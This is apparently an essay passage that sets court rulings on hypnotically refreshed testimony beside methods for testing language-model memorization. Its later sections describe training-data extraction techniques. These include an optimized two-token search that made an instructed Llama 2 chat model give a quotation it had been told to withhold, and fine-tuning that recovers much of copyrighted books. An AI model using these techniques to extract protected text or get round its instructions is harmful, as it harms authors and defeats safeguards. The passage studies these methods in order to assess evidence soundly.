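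On January 30 she saw a psychologist, Samuel Babcock, who taped an interview with her before hypnotizing her. She told him that the bedroom had been "pretty dark", with enough light for outlines but "nothing in detail". She had really seen the man only once, and had noticed nothing about his face except what looked like a light beard or shadows. Babcock saw her taking out her contact lenses and asked how well she could see without them. She had not been wearing them during the attack, and she told him that without them everything was a blur at a couple of feet.

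M.A. first mentioned a tan suede jacket under hypnosis. Before bringing her out of it, Babcock told her that she would not remember what they had talked about but would remember the face "crystal clear, very clearly".

A few days later she picked Clarence Moore out of a set of photographs, and then out of two more sets. He was the only person in all three. At his trial in 1987 she said there was "no question" that he was the man. She said hypnosis had made the face "much clearer", and that without it she thought she would have recognized him but "couldn't have been positive". When the defense confronted her with what she had told Babcock about her eyesight, she replied, "before I was hypnotized that was accurate". Hypnosis in late January could not have improved how well she saw two weeks earlier, so her answer is an example of memory hardening.

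M.A. also identified a suede jacket that the police had taken from Moore's house. It was the only suede garment among the clothes they showed her, and she may have known where the clothes came from. The prosecution had no other evidence to support her identification. The jury convicted Moore on all counts.

In 2001 a federal appeals court overturned Moore's conviction, mainly because of the prosecutor's misconduct, including racist comments in the closing argument. The state wanted to try Moore again, so the New Jersey Supreme Court had reason to reconsider *Hurd*. It first asked a trial judge to hear experts.

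The state's expert was David Spiegel, whose father had hypnotized Jane Sell. He testified that hypnosis does not affect accuracy much but tends to increase confidence, and that its problems are much like those of memory in general. Pashman had argued much the same in 1981. Steven Lynn, a psychologist, testified for the defense that hypnosis makes recall less accurate and that a witness who sincerely believes a false memory may be impossible to cross-examine.

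The other defense expert, Scott Lilienfeld, challenged the reasoning behind the safeguards, which was that a court can find any misleading information by studying a full recording of the session and comparing the witness's accounts from before and after it. But hypnosis appeared to raise the risk of false memories beyond the effect of leading questions. If so, a memory could be false even if the recording showed a flawless session.

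Chief Justice Poritz, writing for the majority, acknowledged that these experts differed from those of 1981 mostly in degree. But Orne, whose safeguards New Jersey had adopted, had since turned against them. In 1984 he and his colleagues wrote that the safeguards could not stop subjects from mixing hypnotic memories with their other memories or from trusting their memories too much. Twenty-six states had also restricted such testimony. The court found that it could not determine whether hypnotically refreshed testimony was as reliable as ordinary recall, or design a process that would make it so. It ruled such testimony generally inadmissible in criminal trials.

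The court did not have to go so far to exclude M.A.'s testimony. *Hurd* would have been enough, because Babcock had often worked for prosecutors and his promise of a clear memory violated the guidelines. A justice who dissented in part would have stopped there. Still, the case shows why the majority had lost faith in safeguards. Babcock had taped most of the session, and the judge at the 1987 trial had found that it complied with *Hurd*. The tape preserved his suggestion about the face word for word, but nobody could tell from the tape what M.A. would have remembered without that suggestion.

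The partial dissent also objected that New Jersey treated victims and defendants unequally. A US Supreme Court ruling nineteen years earlier required the state to let defendants testify after hypnosis, and the dissent argued that victims, whose rights the state constitution also protects, should be allowed to do the same. The majority answered that a victim's rights do not include presenting hypnotically refreshed testimony, and that the strongest protection belongs to the person whose liberty is at stake.

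### Vickie Rock's gun

On July 2, 1983, Vickie Rock shot her husband Frank during a fight in their Arkansas apartment. According to a police officer, she said that Frank had choked her and thrown her against a wall, and that she had picked up the gun, pointed it at the floor, and shot him when he hit her again. The state charged her with manslaughter. She could not remember exactly how the shooting had happened, and her lawyer suggested hypnosis.

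Bettye Back, a neuropsychologist, interviewed Rock for an hour, took notes and then hypnotized her twice, taping both sessions. Rock reported nothing new during either session. Afterwards, she remembered that her thumb had been on the hammer but her finger had not been on the trigger, and that the gun had gone off when Frank grabbed her arm. Her lawyer had an expert examine the gun, which was defective and could fire when hit or dropped, without anyone pulling the trigger.

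The memory was weak evidence by itself, because a woman accused of killing her husband has a motive to remember that she never pulled the trigger, even if she isn't lying. The defect made the memory more credible because the lawyer sent the gun for inspection only after hearing what she remembered. The expert would be expected to find a gun that could misfire if her memory was correct, but would find one only by coincidence if she had imagined it. That coincidence would be less surprising if many guns of that type had the same fault. The inspection could not show that the gun misfired that night.

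The trial judge let the gun expert testify but limited Rock to what she had told Back before hypnosis, which in practice meant what Back's sketchy notes recorded. When Rock tried to describe the day of the shooting, the prosecutor interrupted repeatedly. The judge agreed with him that 99 percent of the account she offered outside the jury's hearing was inadmissible. The jury convicted her, and she received ten years in prison. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that any harm to her defense came from her own decision to undergo hypnosis.

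In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987) the US Supreme Court set that judgment aside by five votes to four. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, traced a defendant's right to testify to the constitutional guarantees of due process, the right to call witnesses, and protection against compelled testimony. States may restrict the right, but not in ways that are "arbitrary or disproportionate" to the purpose of the restriction. The Arkansas rule barred judges from admitting a defendant's posthypnotic testimony even when they found it reliable. In Rock's case the gun supported her memory, tapes of the sessions existed, and the trial judge had found that Back did not suggest answers with leading questions. Blackmun sent the case back so that the Arkansas courts could consider these facts.

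In Rock v. Arkansas (1987), Justice Blackmun accepted that hypnosis can produce suggestion, confabulation and memory hardening, and wrote that scientific understanding of it was "still in its infancy". But he held that a state could not automatically exclude all of a defendant's hypnotically refreshed testimony. It could instead set guidelines, or show that the testimony in a particular case was too unreliable to hear. He also had more faith in trials than the California Supreme Court had shown in People v. Shirley. Cross-examination could expose inconsistencies even in a confident defendant's testimony, and experts and judges' instructions could teach jurors about the risks.

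*Rock* allowed posthypnotic testimony and *Moore* excluded it, but in both cases the state had the burden of proof and lost because the effects of hypnosis were uncertain. Arkansas could not show that posthypnotic memories are always worthless, so it could not bar a defendant from testifying to hers, while New Jersey's prosecutors could not show that the memory they wanted to use against a defendant was reliable. Maryland's highest court has since read *Rock* as protecting only a defendant's own testimony, not that of other defense witnesses.

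### The separate grounds for exclusion

Courts that exclude hypnotically refreshed testimony usually give several reasons together. Extending these rulings to another kind of evidence requires examining each reason separately, because some may apply when others do not.

| Ground for exclusion | Rulings that relied on it |
|---|---|
| Specialists do not generally accept hypnosis as a way of recovering accurate memories | *Mack*, *Shirley*, *Moore* |
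| Nobody can separate the true parts of the memory from the false | *Mack*, *Shirley*, *Moore* |
| The witness may never have perceived what she now remembers | *Mack* |
| Her confidence defeats cross-examination | *Mack*, *Shirley*, *Moore* |
| People give such memories more credit than they deserve | *Shirley*, *Moore* |
| Safeguards cannot cure these faults | *Shirley*, *Moore* |
| Hearings on reliability cost too much or give inconsistent results | *Shirley*, and rulings in Alaska and Massachusetts |

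General acceptance is the formal ground in many of these cases, but it depends on the other grounds. Specialists reject hypnosis as a memory aid because of how it affects accuracy and confidence, and if they changed their minds, this ground would disappear. The second and fourth grounds matter most to the argument. If an expert could identify the true parts of a hypnotic memory, a court could admit only those. If the witness stayed as unsure as she was before hypnosis, cross-examination could bring out her doubts.

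The second ground needs a qualification that Orne himself supplied in an article Pashman quoted. He wrote that no one can tell a real memory from a confabulation "unless there is independent verification". Rock's gun is an imperfect example of such verification. *Mack* is therefore right about what an expert can learn by examining the witness, but independent evidence of what happened sometimes exists.

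How jurors respond is less certain. The *Moore* court cited a 1999 survey in which 88 percent of respondents shared, at least to some degree, the faith in hypnosis that Orne and his colleagues had found among students. It also cited a 2001 study by Coleman and colleagues for the claim that jurors are likely to favor a witness who has undergone hypnosis. The study is more direct evidence than a survey of beliefs, but it was about recovered-memory testimony, and jurors may react differently to a witness who identifies a stranger.

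The burden of assessing each case is the only ground for exclusion that does not depend on hypnosis being unreliable. The Massachusetts court thought it "simply not worth miring the judicial process in individual determinations". A court could say this of a procedure that worked half the time, if it took a week of expert testimony to determine whether it had worked in a particular case. The court would have much less reason to say so if checking were quick and easy.

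The Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar result in *R. v. Trochym* (2007), a murder case. A neighbor first told the police that she had seen the accused leave the victim's apartment on a Thursday, but after hypnosis she said it was Wednesday. Canadian trial judges had been admitting such testimony under guidelines much like New Jersey's. The majority treated hypnosis as a scientific technique whose reliability the prosecution had to establish. It found that the prosecution had not done so, held posthypnotic testimony presumptively inadmissible, and ordered a new trial.

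### What exclusion leaves untouched

Courts that apply per se exclusion usually still admit some of what a hypnotized witness remembered before the session. Even Arkansas let Rock testify to what she could prove she had remembered beforehand. The *Shirley* court went further and barred a hypnotized witness from testifying about the events at all, but section 795 of California's Evidence Code later allowed testimony about memories that the witness had reported, and someone had recorded, before the session. The usefulness of an earlier statement therefore depends on how well it was recorded. Back took her notes to help her conduct a hypnosis session, and Rock's testimony at trial consisted of little beyond what they contained.

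Evidence that investigators find through hypnosis is also admissible if it doesn't depend on the witness's memory. The Arkansas jury heard from the gun expert, although it could not hear the memory that had led to the inspection. The expert's evidence was admissible because anyone can test the gun, including people who have never met the witness. Orne was willing to accept hypnosis for finding leads for the same reason.

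The new evidence must be independent, which can be hard to judge. The New Jersey court refused to count M.A.'s recognition of the suede jacket as support for her identification of Moore, because her memory of the jacket had come out of the same hypnosis session as her clear memory of the face.

### Texas and Charles Flores

Texas courts long admitted posthypnotic testimony under guidelines from *Zani v. State*, a 1988 ruling by the state's highest criminal court. Since September 1, 2023, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 338* (2023) has barred them from admitting, against a criminal defendant, statements that a person made during or after hypnosis performed by a law enforcement agency to improve their recall. The ban covers courtroom testimony about those statements and identifications of the accused, at both the guilt and the punishment stages. It does not exclude any physical evidence,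 or the testimony of any witness identified, that "independently corroborates the ...".

The ban is narrower than the rule in *Moore*. It applies only if the police held the session to investigate the offense now on trial. Lawmakers added that limit in response to the veto of an earlier version, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. The ban restricts only evidence against a defendant, so it would not exclude the testimony of a Texas defendant in Vickie Rock's position. And because it covers sessions that a law enforcement agency performs, it might not apply to either of the New Jersey cases, where a psychiatrist and a psychologist conducted the hypnosis.

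The law also came too late for the defendant whose case helped inspire it. In January 1998, someone shot and killed Betty Black in her home in Farmers Branch, near Dallas. Her neighbor, Jill Barganier, had seen two men get out of a Volkswagen that morning. The defendant's lawyer describes what followed in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Sween, 2026). Barganier described two white men with long hair and picked one of them, Richard Childs, out of a photo lineup. Six days after the murder, a police officer who had never hypnotized anyone hypnotized her to get a better description of the other man.

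The officer told Barganier to imagine watching a documentary about that morning and zooming in on each man's face. She again described the passenger's hair as long, and he asked whether it was neatly cut or trimmed. He also told her she would recall more as time went on. Right after the session, she helped make a computer sketch of a man with long hair. The police then showed her photographs of Hispanic men with very short hair, including Charles Flores, and she did not pick him. Thirteen months later, she saw Flores at the defense table, the only Hispanic person in the courtroom, and told the jury she was "100 percent" sure he was the passenger. The trial judge admitted her testimony under *Zani*, and the jury convicted Flores and sentenced him to death.

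The prosecution had evidence besides Barganier's testimony. *Brief in Opposition* (Creuzot, Yeatts and Lambert, 2026) cites testimony that Flores and Childs spent much of that night together, that Flores believed a drug dealer had cheated him, and that Childs had told him about cash in the Blacks' home. Another witness saw the two men drive off in the Volkswagen shortly before the murder. A second neighbor, who could not positively identify anyone, testified that Flores resembled the passenger. Sween concedes that Flores later tried to destroy the car and fled Texas, but says that no physical evidence put him at the scene and that prosecutors hid deals with their witnesses.

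It is also unclear how much the hypnosis contributed to the identification. Barganier did not recognize Flores immediately after the session, and she saw him in the news in the following months. *Brief for the American Psychological Association as Amicus Curiae* (Ottaviano, Volchok and Schultz, 2026) argues that a face can become familiar through photographs or news reports, and that a witness may then mistakenly place it at the crime. It treats the first test of an eyewitness's memory as the most reliable, and a failure to pick the suspect then as strong evidence of innocence. The hypnosis may have contributed by leading Barganier to expect that she would remember more. A rule against hypnotically refreshed testimony would have excluded her identification, but the news photographs and the courtroom might have led her to make the same mistake without hypnosis.

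Flores was days from execution in 2016 when the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals granted a stay so that he could challenge the hypnosis under a state law on discredited science. Lynn, who had testified in *Moore*, also testified for Flores. The judge who heard the evidence recommended against a new trial, partly because *Zani* was still the law and partly because Lynn's science had been "previously available". According to Sween, the proof of this was testimony that Lynn gave in a Wisconsin civil case some months after the Flores trial. The appeals court denied relief in 2020 and dismissed two later applications without considering their merits.

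*Supreme Court rejects Texas death row inmate's hypnosis appeal* (Ashby, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court refused to review the latest dismissal on June 15, 2026, and gave no reasons. The refusal is not a ruling on hypnosis. Flores had asked whether Texas violated due process by refusing to let him try to prove his innocence, and the state had replied that its own procedural rules settled the matter. The 2023 ban does not help him because it covers only proceedings that began after it took effect. A July newsletter from TCADP (2026), a Texas group that campaigns against the death penalty, listed no executions in the state for that summer, and news searches found no later ruling in the case or execution date for Flores.

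## Prompts that supply the answer they seem to draw out

The second premise of the argument from precedent is that heavy prompting produces content whether or not the model held it before. Stored text is a good test of this because anyone who has the original can check the output against it word for word, whereas a model's answers to leading questions about its opinions have no original to check against.

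### Asking for the text back

The easiest way to make a model produce a passage is to put the passage in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the example of the prompt "Repeat after me" followed by the first sentence of the first Harry Potter novel. A capable chatbot will return the sentence whether or not it trained on the novel. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) made the same point earlier with ChatGPT, which repeated a line from *Star Trek* and some newly written prose equally well.

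Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, tried this on a larger scale with OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and of 3,000 entries that appeared after training ended, and asked it to repeat each passage. It repeated 70.1 percent of the first group exactly and 70.6 percent of the second. Someone reporting only the first figure could truthfully say that OLMo 2 reproduced more than two thousand training passages word for word, but this would be no evidence that it had memorized any of them.

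Researchers have found it hard to define extraction in a way that excludes prompts that supply the answer. As Cooper and colleagues recount, the first paper on extracting training text from language models, in 2021, counted a text as extractable if some prompt made it the model's most likely output. The researchers conceded in a footnote that asking the model to repeat a sentence would meet this definition. Banning such requests doesn't solve the problem, because a tester could ask the model to put the sentence into lower case instead. The 2021 researchers avoided the problem by using only short prompts.

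### Prompts that give away part of the text

The usual test for memorization also quotes the text. The tester gives the model, say, the first 50 tokens of a passage and checks whether it continues with the next 50. This is fair as long as only the continuation counts as a match. The novelist's expert therefore did nothing wrong by quoting half the paragraph in a prompt, provided the claimed match is with the other half.

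A prompt can include words from a passage without quoting them in order. Cooper criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper by Xinyue Liu and colleagues, partly for this reason. Liu and colleagues gave fine-tuned models detailed plot summaries of excerpts from books, asked for a paragraph in the author's style, and looked for runs of at least five words that matched the book. Because summaries often borrow phrases, they discounted any five-word run that also appeared in the prompt.

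Cooper made up an example of what this precaution misses. The prompt contains a summary in which a hobbit named Frodo, with his companion Sam, decided one night to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the imaginary book. The prompt supplied both names and the destination, but it never used five of those words in a row, so all eight count as memorized. The detective who asked Jane Sell whether her attacker was Paul supplied a name in much the same way.

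Some of the paper's matches run to hundreds of words. Cooper accepts these as genuine because no summary could explain them, so the dispute is about the short ones.

### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed allowing any prompt at all but counting how long it is. If a short prompt produces a longer text, they reasoned, the rest of the text must come from the model's weights. They defined the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) of a text y as

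ACR = |y| / |x*|,

where x* is the shortest prompt that makes the model produce exactly y, and the bars mean length in tokens. In their experiments, a ratio above 1 counted as memorization. A repeat-after-me prompt fails because it is longer than the text it contains.

Finding a short prompt takes a computer search. The program starts with a few random tokens and keeps changing them in ways that make the target text more probable. If the search succeeds, the program tries again with a shorter prompt, and if it fails, with a longer one. The resulting prompts are mostly gibberish to a human reader.

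Schwarzschild and colleagues knew that such a search can make a model output almost anything, so they checked for false positives. They used the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and tested 100 random strings of tokens as well as sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained. The search never found a prompt shorter than its target in these tests. With one of the Pythia models, however, it found a shorter prompt for almost half of a set of famous quotations.

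Two years later Cooper and colleagues tried the procedure on Meta's Llama 2 13B with a line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky: "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." The search found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token line, a ratio of 1.21. They then tried a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, about being allowed to imagine the worst but then having to act. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so it cannot have memorized the remark, but the search still found a 22-token prompt for its 23 tokens, a ratio of 1.05.

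Brunson's prompt contained several of the remark's own words, and nothing in the search prevents that. Even the example Schwarzschild and colleagues chose to illustrate their method has this flaw, since their four-token prompt for "To be or not to be, that is the question" includes "TOBE".

A single counterexample with a ratio barely above 1 is a modest result, and Cooper and colleagues had to change the test to get it. In 11 of their 16 runs, the original software reported success for prompts that did not make the model produce the target word for word. So they counted a prompt as successful if it gave the target's tokens an average probability of at least 0.9. At that minimum, the model would produce all 23 tokens of Brunson's remark in only about 9 percent of attempts (0.9^23). They also note that a penalty for reusing the target's words might push the remark's ratio below 1.

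Their objection to the earlier controls is stronger. Tests of random strings and news sentences on Pythia reveal little about how often the search succeeds by accident with quotable remarks on Llama. There is also a general reason to expect such accidents. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a freely chosen prompt token can carry up to log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits of information. A token of ordinary English usually takes far fewer bits to encode, because the model can partly predict it from the preceding tokens. A thorough enough search could therefore find a prompt that makes the model produce an unfamiliar sentence, yet has fewer tokens than the sentence itself. Schwarzschild and colleagues did suggest that users might set a stricter threshold, such as the ratio an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text.

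### Short passages and repeated attempts

A model may also match a short passage by guessing. Given 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry, OLMo 2 predicted the next token correctly for 65 percent of entries in its training data and 58 percent of entries that were not. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a model that is only guessing is more likely to make a mistake over a longer passage.

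Repeated attempts are harder to spot, because a report can leave them out. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts produce at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose each prompt the novelist's expert tries has a 1 percent chance of producing a match with a paragraph the model never saw. After 300 prompts, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The rules of evidence determine whether an expert who shows only the prompt that worked must hand over the other 299.

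The scoring in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* shows how this can happen without anyone hiding anything. The researchers generated 100 outputs for every excerpt, which produced about a hundred times as much text as the book itself. They marked every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book, then pooled the matches from all the outputs. By this measure, the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 percent of some books. But Cooper points out that in 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the model scored 20 to 51 percent even though no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

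Some of those short matches may well reflect memorization. The paper has no control using books published after the models' training, and running the same procedure on such books would have shown roughly how many matches arise without memorization.

### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of control into a formal test, which works as follows:

1. Choose the passage to test.
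2. Collect N control passages that the model cannot have seen. They should resemble the test passage in source, format, length and anything else that affects how predictable they are.
3. Fix the whole procedure before looking at any results, including the model, the rule for choosing prompts and the method of scoring.
4. Run exactly the same procedure on the test passage and on every control.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the test passage) / (N + 1).
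6. Claim memorization only if p is no higher than a limit chosen in advance. Otherwise make no claim.

The score is usually the probability that the model continues the prompt with exactly the right words. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses a line from *The Great Gatsby* to contrast this measure with the older pass-or-fail test. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate the probability without generating text, by feeding in the true passage and multiplying the probabilities the model gives to its successive tokens. Someone who can only send prompts to a chatbot may have to estimate it from repeated attempts.

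The number p is called a conformal p-value. If the test passage were also unseen, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. It would come first with probability 1/(N + 1) and in the top five with probability 5/(N + 1). This holds for any distribution of scores, provided the comparison passages are well matched to the test passage.

Suppose the novelist's expert has 99 controls. If none of them scores as high as her paragraph, p = (1 + 0)/100 = 0.01. If four do, p = (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05. With only nine controls, p could not fall below 0.1, however close the match.

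The test needs no special rule against repeat-after-me prompts. If the model repeats her paragraph and all 99 controls perfectly, the scores are equal, ties count against her, and p = (1 + 99)/100 = 1. The same comparison accounts for repeated attempts, because an expert who tries 300 prompts on her paragraph and keeps the best result must do the same for each control. In the earlier example, about 95 percent of the controls would then also produce a match, so hers would no longer stand out. The psychologists followed the same principle when they gave their unhypnotized students a second attempt at the questions.

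Three cautions apply to the result:

- A p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 1 percent chance that the model never memorized the paragraph. It means that an unseen paragraph would rank this high 1 percent of the time.
- That 1 percent is an average over all the sets of controls the expert might have drawn. With 99 controls, about one set in twenty would set a bar so low that 3 percent or more of unseen passages could clear it.
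- Testing many passages creates the same problem as trying many prompts. An expert who tests 300 pages at the 1 percent level should expect about three false positives even if the model never saw the book. One standard correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. Keeping the risk of any false positive at 5 percent across 300 pages would take at least 5,999 controls.

The hardest part in practice is finding good controls. If the controls are naturally less predictable than the test passage, the test will report memorization too often. Controls that quote older text can make the test miss memorization, because the model may have memorized the quotation. Some texts have no close match at all. Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data of most models, and there are no new stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls. A tester could use other mysteries,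 but would have to make a more cautious claim.

### Wikipedia passages and whole novels

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue with its most probable token at every step.

| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced exactly | False-positive floor |
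|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor comes from the formula for p. At 10 tokens, 91 controls matched, giving (1 + 91)/5,001, or 1.84 percent. This is about a quarter of 7.54 percent, so the procedure would produce roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization even on text the model had never seen. The test cannot identify which passages make up that quarter. At 50 tokens only one control matched, and it contained older text that the model had probably trained on.

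The longer continuations are better evidence of memorization, even though the model rarely reproduced them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized. A 50-token continuation needed only 0.0000089, because passages the model had not seen in training almost never reached even that.

The old and new entries are not perfectly matched. Some entries from 2024 presumably describe people and events that a model trained earlier knew nothing about. This would make them harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memorization, and so make the floor a little too low. The researchers also found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff, which made the floor too high. Removing these raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest setting.

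For whole books, the researchers paired a book from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with a newer book by the same author. They scored overlapping 50-token passages throughout both books and removed any high-scoring passage in the newer book that quoted earlier material. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for instance, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They then rounded the newer book's highest remaining score up to a power of ten and used it as the threshold for the older book.

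| Book in the training data | Later book used as control | Threshold | Share of book above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

A model may know a 50-token passage even if it gives the whole passage a probability of only 10⁻²¹, which works out to an average of about 0.38 for each correct token. Apart from the quotations, no passage in Dan Brown's newer novel scored higher than that. The passages overlap and so are not independent, which means this comparison does not produce a p-value.

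A model trained on reviews and plot summaries of *The Da Vinci Code* will predict the novel's sentences more easily than those of an unfamiliar one, even if it hasn't stored them. The researchers report that 55.6 percent of the book still qualifies if they raise the threshold by a factor of 100,000. Over 50 tokens, though, that factor requires only about 26 percent more probability per token, so familiarity with the story might still account for some of the passages with the weakest evidence.

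Other passages are much harder to explain away. The researchers calculated that the model would produce 12.3 percent of the book with 95 percent probability, given 100,000 attempts at each passage. Those passages have an average probability of at least 0.81 per token. For a passage at the 10⁻²¹ threshold, reaching the same 95 percent would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. A model can therefore hold text that nobody will ever see it produce. The novelist may need to decide whether she is complaining about what the model stores or about what it gives to readers.

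### What a failed test shows

When a passage fails the matched comparison, the result is "no claim" rather than "not memorized", because the test limits how often it wrongly reports memorization but not how often it misses real cases.

In the Wikipedia experiment, with the false-positive rate at 0.1 percent, about 97.3 percent of the 50-token training passages failed the test, compared with about 99.9 percent of unseen ones. A company that points to one failed test has therefore given almost no evidence that the passage was missing from its training data. Most of the training passages that failed may never have been memorized, but a single failure can't show that a particular passage wasn't.

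Tests for memorization may be too narrow. Many count only exact matches, and *The Files are in the Computer* notes that a difference of one token makes them report a failure. They may also check only the model's most probable output and miss a passage that is almost as probable. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment that generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and compared them with the training data. It found much higher rates of extractable memorization than researchers had previously thought.

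Models can also withhold text they are able to produce. Schwarzschild and colleagues asked a chat version of Llama 2 for a famous quote and found that adding two well-chosen tokens to the request made it produce a particular sixteen-word quotation. When they instructed the model not to give famous quotes, it refused the plain request, but a new search found nearly as few tokens that made it produce the same quotation. The compression argument is convincing here because two tokens can carry at most about 30 bits, too little to spell out sixteen words.

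A failed test would mean more if the tester also showed that the procedure usually works. If it recovered 95 of 100 comparable passages that the model was known to have memorized, and then failed on the novelist's paragraph, the company would have a reasonable argument.

### Completing text the model never saw

Some researchers doubt that reproducing a passage shows memorization. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch and collected 50-token sequences whose second half it could produce when given the first. They deleted those sequences from the training data and trained a new model on the rest, which could still complete about 40 percent of them. This seems to weaken the novelist's case, since the company could argue that her paragraph came from a model that never trained on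 it.

The details are less helpful to the company, because the 40 percent figure comes from deleting only exact copies. When Liu and colleagues deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the figure fell to about 1 percent, and what remained was mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They also searched the original training data for a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. They found no case of the model composing a distinctive passage independently.

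*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a smaller OLMo 2 model and found that the memorized sequences were especially likely to be software licenses and other boilerplate. Such text exists in many slightly different versions, so deleting exact copies of one version leaves many others for the model to learn from.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object on different grounds. They argue that because people can coerce a model into producing almost any string, producing one does not prove memorization. A model may also work out an answer it never saw, such as the sum of two numbers. They propose measuring how much better the model predicts a text than a reference model does. In bits, this comes to

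log₂(p_model / p_reference),

or zero if the reference model does better. If the reference gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the model under test gives it 2⁻⁴⁰, the model has memorized 60 bits of it.

Cooper and colleagues reply that neither paper removed near-duplicates from the text it treated as unseen. A model trained on a near-copy of a passage has in effect trained on the passage itself. They add that a false positive under one procedure does not undermine a claim based on another procedure with proper controls. The criticism about near-duplicates is a little unfair to Liu and colleagues, who reported the near-duplicates themselves and whose strictest filter removed most of them. They also concluded that exact overlap is a poor definition of what a model has trained on. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, is an author of both the Cooper and Liu papers, which suggests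 that the two sides' views are fairly close.

The method of Morris and colleagues is also closer to the matched comparison than their criticism suggests. Both subtract what a good model could have predicted anyway. Morris and colleagues do this by giving the same text to a different model, while the matched comparison gives different text to the same model.

The novelist's matching paragraph proves little by itself. If it matches her text more closely than a good set of controls does, it becomes strong evidence that the model trained on her words or something very close to them. But a near-copy could have come from a review, a fan site or a pirated edition, so the match would not show that the company had used the book itself.

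## Fine-tuning that brings back stored text and facts

A tester can identify what a prompt supplied and attribute the rest of the output to the model. The contribution of fine-tuning is harder to separate because fine-tuning changes the model's weights. If the novelist's expert gets the disputed paragraph only after training the model on the novelist's other pages, the expert has to show that the model had already stored the paragraph and did not learn it from that training.

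### Telling revival from teaching

Revival and teaching differ in where the information came from. Call the original weights w₀, the fine-tuning examples D, and the new weights w₁. The training program computes w₁ from w₀, D and some random numbers, and uses nothing else. Information theory then limits what the new weights can contain about a disputed text Y:

I(Y; w₁) ≤ I(Y; D) + I(Y; w₀ | D).

The left side is the information about Y in the new weights, in bits. The first term on the right is the information about Y in the examples, and the second is what the old weights add for someone who already has the examples. If the examples contain no information about Y, any information about it in the new weights must have come from the old ones.

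The novelist's other pages may not meet that condition. Novelists reuse phrases, and an essayist may print the same piece in two collections, so an author's other books can reveal part of the one in dispute. The formula also leaves out two ways the book can influence the output without going through the fine-tuning examples. The prompt may reveal some of the text, or an expert may use the book to choose a model, by fine-tuning fifty and keeping the one that matches it.

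Training the model on an unrelated author closes or very nearly closes the first route. The expert can measure what gets through by any route by running the whole procedure on a book the model cannot have seen. If someone kept a copy of the model from an earlier stage of training, the expert can also look for the paragraph there.

### Training on one author and testing on others

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026; released in March, revised in November), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tried several of these precautions on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results do not show how current models would behave.

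The procedure had five steps:

1. Cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words.
2. Have GPT-4o summarize each excerpt at about half its length, naming the characters and keeping the sentences in order.
3. Fine-tune a model to expand such summaries into the original excerpts.
4. Give the fine-tuned model summaries of a book it was not fine-tuned on, and collect 100 outputs for each.
5. Mark every run of five or more words that an output shares with any part of the book. Then remove the runs of five or more words that also appear in the prompt.

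Coverage is the share of the book's words still marked at the end. For example, a summary of part of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* contained the book's phrase "a return to traditional values", so the model's repetition of that phrase did not count toward coverage.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage averaged 7.36 percent across the 81 books, and it never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on an author's books, leaving one out, and then tested them on that book. They did this for 30 books by 15 authors, and average coverage rose to 35.24 percent.

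In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. Coverage averaged 48.54 percent. The two experiments used different books, and the second set included many huge bestsellers, so the higher average does not mean that fine-tuning on Murakami extracts more of other authors' books than fine-tuning on those authors' own work.

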